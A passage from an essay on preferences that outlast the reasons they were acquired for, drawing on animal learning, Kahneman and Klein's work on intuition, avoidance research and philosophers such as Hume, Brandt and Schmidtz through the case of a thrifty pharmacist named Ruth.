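| The grocer's love of money | Yes, and money would still buy things, but he no longer wants them | Yes, if he thinks about what he needs | Rarely, because every deposit pleases him | Little to him, though the money could help others |
| The banker's longing for the sea | Yes, if the wages were what made him love it | Yes | Only if he goes sailing | The price of a boat |
| The rats' cue for sugar water | Yes, but the sugar water then lost its value | They know the sugar water is bad, but may not connect this with the cue | Yes, if the cue keeps appearing without food | Some wasted presses |
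| A food blamed for an illness | No | Usually | Rarely, because the person avoids the food | Little for a sauce, a lot for a staple food |
| "Do no harm", applied to a vaccine | Yes, in most other situations | Often not, even with the death rates in front of them | Almost never, because nobody sees which child the vaccine would have saved | A few extra deaths per 10,000 children |
| A program that learns a means as an end | Yes, as long as the program moves on to the end | No | Only if people keep correcting it | Possibly everything the person wanted |

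How much harm the error does depends little on whether the link was ever true. Béarnaise sauce never made Seligman ill, but all he lost by his mistake was a sauce. In the three-state example, the means really did lead to the end, and the program still did as badly as it could. Knowing about the error doesn't always correct it, since Seligman knew the sauce wasn't to blame and it still tasted foul to him.

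The grocer and the patient may both admit that their evaluations are out of date, but the grocer still gets pleasure from his. He enjoys checking his balance every evening, and he would lose that if he were cured of his love of money. The patient would lose nothing by being cured of her aversion, and she could eat rice again. Refusing rice does spare her a nasty taste, but rice tastes nasty to her only because of the aversion.

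The patient is usually worse off than the grocer because she needs food now, while he mostly gives up things he has stopped wanting. But a miser who sits in the cold because he can't bear to pay for heating has lost more than a patient who can't face rice but happily eats potatoes.

### Why store evaluations at all

An agent that recalculated everything would avoid these errors but make others. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) points out that working out the consequences of an action takes time and memory, and that mistakes can build up with each step.

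Suppose someone predicts each step of a plan correctly nine times out of ten, and the errors are independent. They will get a whole two-step plan right 81 per cent of the time, but a ten-step plan only 35 per cent of the time. A stored evaluation that is right 70 per cent of the time would be worse than planning for the two-step plan and much better for the ten-step one. It doesn't depend on a chain of predictions, because it sums up how well things have turned out before. However, it needs a lot of experience and changes slowly.

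To see when each method works better, Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that had to press a lever and then go to a food tray. The simulated rat estimated the value of each action by both methods, kept track of how uncertain each estimate was, and acted on the more certain one.

Early in training, the rat relied on calculation. One new fact, such as that there is food in the tray, immediately changes the calculated value of every action that leads there, but changes stored values only gradually. After long training, the stored value became the more certain guide to pressing the lever, because calculating that value took an extra step. Calculation remained more certain for going to the tray, which was right next to the food. It also remained more certain when the rat had two actions that earned two different foods, because the rat then had less experience of each.

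Real rats behave similarly after long training, though there is less evidence that they keep adjusting their visits to the tray. Daw and colleagues wanted to explain this general pattern, not to match exact figures. The model may describe rats better than people, since extra training has not reliably made people more habitual in the laboratory.

In Daw and colleagues' account, relying on a stored value is sensible whenever it is likely to be more accurate than planning. Both methods pursue the same rewards, whereas some economists have suggested that impulses interfere with a more rational planner. A stored value should do well in a stable environment that the agent knows thoroughly, especially if the reward is many steps away. It also has an advantage when one situation can lead at random to many others, since a planner would have to consider them all. Planning should do better when experience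 is scarce or things change unexpectedly.

A method that is more accurate on average can still be wrong in a particular case. Spoiling the food away from the lever doesn't make the simulated rat less certain of the stored value, so the rat keeps relying on it.

An agent can also combine the two methods by planning a few steps ahead and using a stored value for the rest. A chess player does this when they work out the next three moves and judge the resulting position by feel. Daw and colleagues suggest that rats may do something similar when they work for a cue. The rat predicts that pressing the lever will produce the cue, then relies on the cue's stored value without considering the food. This gives another explanation of Parkinson's result. The rats may have pressed to see the cue because they stopped planning one step before the food, without having come to want the cue for its own sake.

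Rigoli applies the argument about saving effort to money. Money leads to good things in most situations, so people can pursue it without working out each time what it will buy. But they could do this by treating money as a subgoal, an intermediate target dropped when it stops being useful. Rigoli accepts that a subgoal is only a means. Saving effort therefore explains why the grocer would store a high value for money, but not why he would still want it after thinking about how little he needs.

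### When experience earns trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) is by two psychologists who expected to disagree about when to trust intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how it goes wrong, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts who use it well. They found that they mostly agreed. Both think an intuition is likely to be skilled if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the person has had enough practice in it, with quick and clear feedback.

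Fire commanders often meet both conditions, and after years of fires they can notice signs that a building is about to collapse. Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Nobody can learn to pick shares this way from public information, because the price already reflects any information that would help. A regular environment can still involve luck, as in poker, where players learn which bets are good even though many good bets lose.

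How sure people feel about a stored evaluation is a poor guide to whether it is safe to act on. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt strongly that he knew how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling did not weaken. Similarly, the strength of the grocer's attachment to money is weak evidence of whether money still does him any good.

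He once had good grounds for it. He had decades of practice in the shop, and he soon found out what a good or bad week's takings meant for him. Retirement is a different situation, and Kahneman and Klein stress that skill often fails to carry over even to closely related tasks. For example, financial analysts may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced.

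Moral rules can fail for the same reason. Rigoli cites research suggesting that people acquire their ethical values mainly in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them afterwards. A parent deciding about a vaccine gets almost none of the immediate feedback that a child gets after hitting another child.

Seligman's aversion came from a single meal and met neither condition. If he had tried the sauce again, the foul taste would have seemed to confirm that something was wrong with it.

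Kahneman and Klein describe a more disastrous case of misleading feedback. A physician in the early twentieth century often had an intuition that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. The chemotherapy patient is in a similar position, because the harmless drink now makes her feel sick, which seems to confirm her aversion to it.

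These conditions apply only partly to preferences. Kahneman and Klein discuss judgements that can turn out to be right or wrong. "More money will make my life easier" is a judgement of this kind, and experience can show the grocer that it has become false. But if he wants money for itself, he isn't predicting anything, so no later event can prove him mistaken. His pleasure in each deposit comes from his love of money, so it isn't evidence that he is right to love it.

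### Conditions for harmlessness

Even a poorly founded evaluation may do no damage. Five conditions make it more likely that acting on one is harmless:

- The link still holds where the agent is acting.
- The agent notices when it fails.
- Pursuing the means does not crowd out the end.
- The agent does not pursue the means far beyond the range in which they learned its value.
- The acquired end costs little or is rewarding in itself.

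Acting on a stored evaluation can be a mistake even when the means it favours can still achieve the original goal. Suppose a shopkeeper opens every evening to pay for a family holiday. The extra takings would cover the holiday, but the work never leaves time to take it. The program that keeps pursuing the means and never turns to the goal makes the same mistake.

Noticing a failure helps only if it changes the evaluation. One reminder would probably get the commuter to take a different train, but Seligman still disliked the sauce after learning about the stomach flu.

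A means can also harm something else without affecting its original end. Suppose the man who took up walking for his blood pressure develops a bad knee. His drug controls his blood pressure, so an hour's walk each day no longer affects it, but the walking could leave him unable to walk at all.

Stored evaluations failed in Hsee's experiment with jokes because people went beyond the familiar range, and many earned more than they had time to enjoy. Such evaluations can also fail within that range, because the world can change while the agent behaves as before. Allport's workman is no more careful than he was as a young man, but his standards now cost him money.

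An acquired end isn't safe just because it is rewarding, either, since a drug can be very rewarding and still ruin the person who takes it. If a preference leads to little loss over a whole lifetime, counting everyone it affects, it is harmless more or less by definition. But people tend to judge the loss one occasion at a time. When the grocer turns down lunch with a friend to save £20, he misses only one lunch, but doing so every month for three years may end the friendship.

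A preference doesn't have to meet all five conditions to be safe for the agent's own purposes. If the means still leads to the end, the agent would notice if it stopped doing so, pursuing the means leaves room for the end, and the situation is familiar, then acting on the stored evaluation should work about as well as recalculating, with less effort. It may still be unsafe for other people, since a pickpocket's preference for open handbags may meet all four of these conditions.

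When a preference no longer serves its original purpose, whether it is harmless depends on how much a person or animal loses by acting on it and how rewarding it is in itself. The banker earns nothing by sailing at weekends, but he can afford the boat and loves being at sea. The rats waste a few presses. When the students apply their rule against causing harm to the vaccine, the rule no longer serves its purpose, and more children die with no reward to make up for the harm. The students are also unlikely to discover this from experience.

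### Why avoidance is hard to correct

Someone who wrongly believes that a restaurant is good will eat there and find out, but they will stay away if they wrongly believe it is bad. Mistaken avoidance therefore persists even when the person is willing to learn, because they never have the experience that would correct them.

Fazio, Eiser and Shook, in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), studied this with a computer game in which players had to survive on a planet where the only food was beans. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 points of energy, and eating a bad one took away 10. Players who refused a bean learned nothing about it.

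In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and then judged them as good or bad. They were right about 77 per cent of the bad beans but only 61 per cent of the good ones. To test whether this was because people pay more attention to losses, Fazio and colleagues ran another version in which they told some players what a refused bean would have done. Those players judged good and bad beans equally well, while players who learned only from the beans they accepted still did worse on the good ones. This suggests that people missed good beans because they had refused them, not because losses were easier to remember.

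In a later experiment, 75 students got a tip before they started. A note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, told them either that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. A second note vouched for the advice. The tip was true for only some of the students. Beans of this kind came up 15 times during the game.

Students who had read a false tip that the beans were good soon discovered the mistake. By the fourth time, they avoided the beans as often as students who had received a correct warning. Students who had read a false tip that the beans were bad ate far fewer from the start, and this hardly changed during the game. At the end, they were much worse at judging these beans than any other group. To them, the tip seemed to have worked, since they had followed it and nothing bad had happened.

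A few students ignored the false warning and tried the beans anyway. Among all the students whose beans were good, the number of times a student ate the beans correlated at 0.89 with how accurately that student judged them afterwards. This fits the explanation well, though some students seem to have repeated the tip at the end regardless of what they had done during the game.

A student who tried one bean and then acted on the result could gain up to 150 points over the 15 chances if the beans were good, and would lose only 10 if they were bad, so trying one was worthwhile if there was more than a 1 in 16 chance that the warning was wrong. The real gain was smaller because energy could not go above 100, but most students who received the false warning still had good reason to try a bean or two.

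Testing an aversion is sometimes dangerous. Someone who refuses every wild mushroom will never learn which ones are safe, but they miss only a few good meals, and a single mistake could kill them. Mistaken avoidance is a problem mainly when the thing avoided is valuable and trying it would do little harm, as with the patient's rice.

The students had only read that the beans were bad, but experiments with electric shocks show that avoidance can also preserve a fear that began with real danger. Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, taught people that a signal came before a shock and that they could prevent the shock by pressing a button. The experimenters then stopped the shocks but kept presenting the signal. People who could still press the button continued to expect a shock. They could easily credit the button for their safety, although there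 was no longer any shock to prevent.

Other studies suggest that the type of precaution matters. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent, but finds in two experiments that a precaution prevented extinction if it ruled out the threat completely. Precautions that take little effort may be especially persistent, because people have little reason to give them up. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* gives the example of carrying anxiety pills, which other people may not even notice. Each time someone carries the pills and nothing happens, they miss a chance to learn that they would have been fine without them.

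Avoiding a danger may also be pleasant. Rigoli reports that animals prefer options that produce a signal they have learned to associate with the absence of a shock. It isn't clear whether they want the signal for its own sake or only for the safety it indicates. If people come to like such signals for their own sake, a precaution could remain attractive even after the fear has faded.

Food aversions are harder to correct than the students' mistake about the beans. A student who tried one good bean would see their energy rise, but a patient who tries rice again finds it tastes horrible, which gives her another reason to avoid it.

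The grocer may have a similar problem. His saving looks like pursuing something he loves, but it also lets him avoid the pain of spending. If he never pays for a good dinner, he can't find out whether he would enjoy it enough to forget the bill.

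## Whether to keep a preference whose reason is false

When Ruth was a child, her family had to buy less coal if they bought a new coat, so she learned never to pay for anything she could do without. She is now a 58-year-old hospital pharmacist with no mortgage and a secure pension, but she still hates spending money. When she visits her sister, she takes the overnight coach for £18 instead of the train for £70, even though the coach hurts her back and she knows she can afford the train.

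As a girl, Ruth correctly believed that spending would leave her family short. That belief would now be false, and she no longer holds it, but she still dislikes spending. Should she try to get rid of this dislike, or does it deserve as much respect as anything else she cares about?

### Correcting the preference with facts

The simplest answer is that people should give up a preference when the reason for it turns out to be false. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, thought this happens without any struggle. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once somebody convinces him that it isn't. If he does something only as a means to an end, he becomes indifferent to it when he learns that it won't work.

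This is hard to dispute for a derived preference. If Ruth avoids the train only because she thinks the fare will leave her short of money, checking her bank balance removes her reason without anyone telling her what to value. But Ruth has checked her balance and still hates to pay, much as some people still can't stand a food they know never harmed them.

Hume could say that Ruth's dislike no longer rests on the old belief, but then he would have no grounds for calling it unreasonable. He held that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false supposition or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve their end. Even then, he thought, it is strictly speaking the judgement that is unreasonable, not the passion. He also thought that people can prefer what they admit is their own lesser good without being unreasonable. So Ruth could agree that the train would do her more good, take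 the coach anyway, and make no mistake that Hume would recognise. On his account, her preference should disappear if it is derived, and it isn't contrary to reason if it has become original.

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that can count against original preferences too. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt applied it to desires that would persist even if the person did not think about consequences at all. In the test, the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, though therapists usually use that name for a different treatment. He considered a desire irrational if it would not survive the process, and rational otherwise.

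According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person may draw on the accepted science of the day, publicly available evidence and logic. Ruth might spend ten minutes every evening with her pension statement, picture herself at 80 in a warm house, and imagine stepping off the train without a stiff back. If her dislike of paying for the train would fade after a few months of this, Brandt would call the dislike irrational.

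Brandt's test is attractive because it relies only on facts. He ruled out the influence of admired people, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of them might bring in somebody else's values. For example, Ruth's dislike doesn't become irrational because her sister calls her mean.

But some harmful desires would pass Brandt's test. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in early childhood that nothing will extinguish them, and that his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater may know all the dangers and still want to eat, and that an alcoholic may still want to drink after losing his family, job and friends. If the facts don't change what they want, their desires are rational by Brandt's definition. Ruth's dislike may also pass, because she learned it when she was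 six. If she had picked it up at 30, during a year out of work, the evening sessions might have removed it. But learning the dislike earlier hardly seems to make it more rational.

The methods Brandt excludes add to the problem. Ruth might lose her dislike through systematic desensitisation, using gradually larger bills, but Brandt would not count that result because it depends on induced relaxation. It seems she also could not just take the train a few times and see how she felt, because his process consists only of reflection.

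Sennett also complains that Brandt considers how a person's desires would respond to the facts, but not how they should. Suppose Ruth has a brother with the same upbringing, savings and dislike of spending. They both do the evening exercise, and his dislike fades while hers doesn't. Brandt would have to call the brother's dislike irrational and Ruth's rational, although the facts count equally against both. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* contains the related criticism that Brandt has distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is not the same as distinguishing rational from irrational ones.

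Some good desires might fail the test. Ruth's affection for her sister might not survive if she spent every evening going over 40 years of her sister's small unkindnesses, accurately and in detail. Brandt would want her to remember the kindnesses as well. But somebody has to decide how long she spends on each and how vividly she pictures them, and the result may depend on that decision.

Sennett suggests dividing desires into three groups instead of two. A desire would be irrational if the facts would change it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and neither if they would make no difference. Ruth's stubborn dislike would then be neither. That seems more accurate than calling it rational, but it doesn't help her decide what to do.

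Ruth can get some advice from Peter Railton's version of the idea, which Loeb (1995) quotes. Railton holds that what is good for a person is what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid knowledge of themselves and their situation, and made no errors of reasoning. A fully informed Ruth might still flinch at £70 and yet want the actual Ruth to stop flinching. This version also handles the case of the alcoholic, who may crave a drink even when he knows all the facts but would be unlikely to choose to have the craving. However, the answer now depends on what Ruth thinks of her dislike, and not only on whether the facts would remove it.

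### Treating it like any other end

Ruth might reply that every preference has an origin. Perhaps she loves chess only because an uncle who wanted a quiet afternoon taught her to play. Nobody would tell her to give up chess after hearing this, so she might ask why she should have to give up thrift because of how she learned it.

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, gives her some support by separating people's reasons for acquiring an end from their reasons for pursuing it. He imagines a teenager, Kate, who badly wants to settle on a career but doesn't yet know which. She chooses surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier aim a *maieutic* end, after Socrates's comparison of teaching with midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another end. Once she has a career she can stop looking for one, but her work as a surgeon doesn't become pointless, as it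 would if she had wanted it only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige.

Schmidtz gives his own love of writing as another example. It may have helped him get a university job, but he finds it implausible that he would have to lose the desire to write when he retired. Similarly, Ruth became thrifty because her family was poor, but that need not be why she is thrifty now.

Schmidtz also considers ends that people never chose. He thinks such an end can be rational, in a sense, if acquiring it served an end the person had at the time, as Ruth's thrift served her wish to be warm when she was six. He adds that people don't need a reason to have an end they find themselves with, but do need a reason to reject it. Ruth could therefore ask her critics what is wrong with thrift, without having to justify it herself.

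Ruth's feelings matter too, whatever caused them. If her sister is planning an expensive birthday dinner, she should consider that Ruth will be miserable about the bill, even if she finds Ruth's attitude to money absurd. But this is only a reason to spare Ruth distress, and it supports helping her stop minding the expense just as much as it supports choosing a cheaper dinner.

The main difficulty with this answer is that a good reason for acquiring an end may not be a good reason for keeping it. Schmidtz says he is explaining how the choice of an end can be rational, not how the end itself can be. And if an end counts just because somebody has it, a preference based on a mistake can gain a claim to be satisfied just by lasting long enough. Suppose Ruth's mother had forgotten about £5,000 in a savings account, so the family never needed to go cold. Ruth's dislike of spending would feel the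 same as it does now, and anyone who thinks origins are irrelevant would have to give it the same weight. They could accept this, since people also fall in love through misunderstandings and stay happily married. But Ruth might well feel differently about her thrift if she found out about the account.

Schmidtz compares ends by asking how much each gives a person to live for. A thrifty life can do quite well by this standard. He observes that people who build model ships want the work to be delicate and difficult, and would see no point in a ship that took a moment to assemble. Ruth may enjoy making one chicken last four days for much the same reason.

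He also describes a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important, partly because his devotion to it has withered his ability to care about anything else. The man is completely satisfied with his choices, but he might have been capable of greater satisfaction with different ones. If Ruth visits her sister less often every year because of the fare, her thrift is beginning to weaken her ability to care about other things too. Hating to spend also gives her much less to live for than enjoying a bargain does, because she could satisfy her hatred of spending completely by staying at home.

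### Whether the preference is her own

Ruth might be proud of her thrift or ashamed of it. Some philosophers think this determines whether she should keep it. Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. Gerald Dworkin built on this idea when he described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. If Ruth approves of her dislike of spending, it is part of the person she wants to be, but if she wishes it would go away, she can treat it as a problem to overcome or work around.

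This leaves the decision to the person who has to live with the result. It also explains why two people with the same feeling might reasonably respond to it differently. For example, a monk who has taken a vow of poverty may hate spending as much as Ruth does and be glad to feel that way.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, repeats an objection by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants not to have such disobedient desires. If this higher-order preference decides the matter, she should suppress her reluctance, yet the reluctance may be more independent of her upbringing. Similarly, suppose Ruth would love to take the train but disapproves of herself for wanting to, because her mother taught her that comfort is a waste of money. Her approval of thrift then comes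 from the same upbringing as the thrift itself, so it adds little support for keeping it.

An alternative is to look at how the preference formed. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called this *adaptive preference formation*, in which people unconsciously change what they want to fit what they can get. Perhaps Ruth did something similar as a girl, when her family couldn't afford the seaside and she decided it was noisy and vulgar. She could go now, but she still doesn't want to.

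Elster thought such preferences undermine autonomy, but he had trouble explaining why. He described autonomy only as what remains after we set aside desires that formed in suspect ways. As Colburn points out, we would already need to know what autonomy is to decide which ways are suspect. Elster also approved of people who deliberately adjust their wants to their circumstances, which he called character planning. Suppose a girl knows her family can afford only plain food and teaches herself to like it. She and the fox both end up wanting what they can have. The fox's change was unconscious, but that alone can't explain the difference, because people also come to want food and sleep without deciding to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy.

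Colburn himself answers that the fox is under *covert influence*, meaning that he is necessarily unaware of what explains his preference. He could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he admitted that he believed it only because he can't reach them. The girl who learns to like plain food, by contrast, can continue while knowing exactly what she is doing.

On this definition, Ruth's low opinion of the seaside is suspect, because she might book a week in Whitby if she realised where that opinion came from. Her dislike of spending seems to pass, since she can explain how she came by it and still has it. But her dislike of spending hurts her back and keeps her from her sister, while she may lose very little by missing the seaside. Colburn's test may show whether a preference is Ruth's own, but it doesn't show whether the preference is good for her.

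Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that adaptive preferences lack autonomy if injustice helped to cause them. Suppose an employer cheated Ruth's father, which left the family poor, and Ruth came to want little because she could have little. The hospital now offers her less than it pays her colleagues, and she cheerfully accepts. Enoch's view gives us a reason to doubt that her consent makes the low pay fair. We would not have that reason if a flood had made the family poor instead, even if Ruth felt the same.

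This is more useful for deciding how other people may treat Ruth than for advising her, because the coach is equally hard on her back whoever was to blame for the jam jars. Enoch also distinguishes living by one's own deepest commitments from having the last word, both of which people call autonomy. If Ruth's sister secretly cancels the coach and books the train, she may bring Ruth's life closer to what Ruth cares about most, but she still takes the decision away from Ruth.

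### Checking how it turns out

Ruth could instead treat her dislike as evidence. In *Practical Induction* (1997), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argued that people learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as they learn what is true. They notice how particular things turn out, draw general conclusions, and apply them to new cases. Pleasure and displeasure play a role somewhat like that of observations in science.

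Seen this way, Ruth's dislike is a stored evaluation that sums up years in which spending went badly. How much she should trust it depends on how well it has served her in situations like her current one. Some philosophers take a similar view of moral intuitions.

She could find out by keeping a notebook. Before each purchase she dreads, she writes down how much she expects to regret it, and a month later, how much she does. Suppose she makes 20 such purchases, expects to regret them all, and regrets only four, all of them kitchen gadgets. She could then rely on her dislike in kitchen shops and overrule it at the railway station, without having to keep or lose it entirely.

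The dislike may also affect her observations. She might spend the whole journey thinking about what else she could have bought with the £70, and conclude that she doesn't enjoy travelling by train. Waiting a month before she judges would help a little. It would help more if her sister gave her some non-refundable train tickets. If Ruth enjoyed those journeys but not the ones she paid for herself, she would know that she disliked paying for the train rather than travelling on it.

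Evidence also has to be evidence of something, so Millgram's approach makes sense only if Ruth's wants can be right or wrong about what is good for her. Hume denied that a passion can be right or wrong in this way. He wrote that his being angry no more represented something else than his being over five feet tall did. On his view, Ruth can be wrong about the fare or about how her back will feel, but her dislike of paying can't itself be mistaken.

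Ordinary speech supports Millgram's view, since people often say they were wrong to want something even when they got exactly what they expected. Hume could answer that they have only stopped wanting it. Ruth's notebook would be useful to her either way, because she already cares about how much she will regret a purchase. But it would not show whether she had discovered what was good for her or only learned more about her feelings.

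### Whether there is anything to go back to

Ruth can forget about thrift and go back to what she wanted it for only if she has a more basic preference, perhaps for security, that would still be there without the thrift.

Richard Bradley has questioned whether people have basic preferences at all. He was responding to the economist Ken Binmore, who in Bradley's account calls a preference intrinsic if nothing we could learn would change it. Bradley points out that people want to be rich, attractive and healthy in most circumstances, but not if others would envy them enough to kill them. He thinks even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Ruth's wish for security depends on beliefs too, because she doesn't want it if it means being fed and housed for life in prison.

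Strohmaier and Messerli can accept these examples, because an original preference can be conditional. If Bradley means that every preference rests on another, Ruth's reasons must either continue forever or form a circle. They can't continue forever, because a brain has limited storage. A circle would be an odd justification, since Ruth would be saving in order to be secure and wanting to be secure so that she could keep saving. Strohmaier and Messerli also point to matters of taste. Someone may prefer the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5 and have no further reason for it.

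The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker suggested the opposite extreme in 1977, that everyone has the same basic preferences and that these never change. On their account, people who follow fashion have a constant wish for social distinction rather than changing tastes. They could say that Ruth has always wanted peace of mind and that saving is how she gets it. But we could describe almost anyone's behaviour this way, so the fit is weak evidence that the description is true of Ruth.

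Strohmaier and Messerli give good reason to think that people have some original preferences, as long as two preferences can't each derive from the other. That doesn't mean Ruth still has the original preference that led to her thrift. At six, she may have wanted her mother to stop crying over the jam jars, and her mother died 20 years ago.

Schmidtz thinks a circle of ends is possible if it forms over time. People start with an unchosen wish to survive. Having things to live for helps them survive, so they have a reason to acquire other ends, and they then want to survive for the sake of those ends. He compares the original wish to a launching pad, which a rocket has to leave behind. His view is compatible with Strohmaier and Messerli's argument, because his circle includes reasons for acquiring ends as well as reasons for pursuing them, and Kate still pursues surgery for its own sake. But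 it makes "go back to what you first wanted" seem poor advice, because an adult's ends can support one another and the earliest need not matter most.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) proposes a definition of human values to help people design AI systems that learn them. Like the researchers who study reward models, he distinguishes reward from value. He proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which people have received rewards, so that people come to value those situations for their own sake. He thinks the good or bad feelings people attach to a concept may be how the brain stores at least part of that concept's value.

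Such feelings can spread from one situation to those that lead to it. In one of Sotala's examples, a person who is afraid of snakes turns down trips to the zoo, then becomes anxious about any occasion when somebody might suggest the zoo. Ruth's dislike of being cold may have spread in the same way, first to an empty jar, then to price tags, and finally to friends who suggest a restaurant.

If Sotala is right, Ruth's dislike of spending is one of her real values rather than something covering them up, and she acquired it in much the same way as her love of her sister's company. If she gave up everything she had learned to value through its connection with some other reward, she would have little left except what evolution made rewarding, such as food, warmth and certain emotions.

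The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Sotala cites a study in which high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviour predicted how much they engaged in it. He also cites rats that normally dislike a very salty taste but start to want and like it when they are short of salt. These findings show that feelings can guide choices and adjust to an animal's needs, but not that all human values are stored estimates of reward. Sotala calls the definition preliminary. He focuses on what people like and mostly sets aside what they want without liking, because he suspects such wants are closer to compulsions.

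Even if the definition is correct, it doesn't settle what Ruth should do, because a stored estimate of reward can be wrong. Sotala gives an example of how people can revise a value without abandoning it. American law traditionally gave landowners the space above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because it allowed a new way of travelling and did landowners little harm. To see this, people had to know why ownership mattered, not just that landowners wanted it.

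Ruth could revise her thrift in the same way. It once kept her family from running out of money and from wasting what they had. She can now pay for comfort without running out, but she can still waste money. If she stopped minding the train fare but still minded throwing food away, she would keep all the benefit she still gets from her thrift.

### Where the answers disagree

If Ruth still believed that she was poor, almost everyone would start by showing her the bank statement. People disagree about whether she should keep the preference once she knows the facts. The table compares Brandt's test with the view that the answer depends on whether she endorses the preference.

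| Would reflecting on the facts remove her dislike? | Is she glad to have it? | Brandt's test | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Irrational | Reject it |
| Yes | Yes | Irrational | Keep it |
| No | No | Rational | Reject it |
| No | Yes | Rational | Keep it |

In the second row, Ruth is proud of a dislike that a few months of reflection would remove. Reflection might remove her pride too, and then the two views would soon agree. The third row is more troubling for Brandt, because Ruth has faced all the facts and wants to be rid of the dislike, yet she can't call it irrational by his test. Railton's version would probably support her.

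Other disagreements would remain even if we knew everything about Ruth's psychology. Elster and Enoch think that a preference's history can count against it. Schmidtz thinks that history can explain why an end was worth acquiring, but that Ruth still has to ask what the end gives her to live for now. Millgram and Hume disagree about whether a want can be mistaken when every belief behind it is true.

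The answers also differ over whether Ruth would lose anything if her dislike of spending disappeared. Suppose a harmless pill would remove it overnight. If the dislike matters only because spending distresses her, she should take the pill, since she could then enjoy the train and the birthday dinner. If she values thrift for its own sake, she has a reason to refuse, just as she would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her sister. If she would take the first pill without hesitation, she probably doesn't value thrift for its own sake, however much she hates spending.
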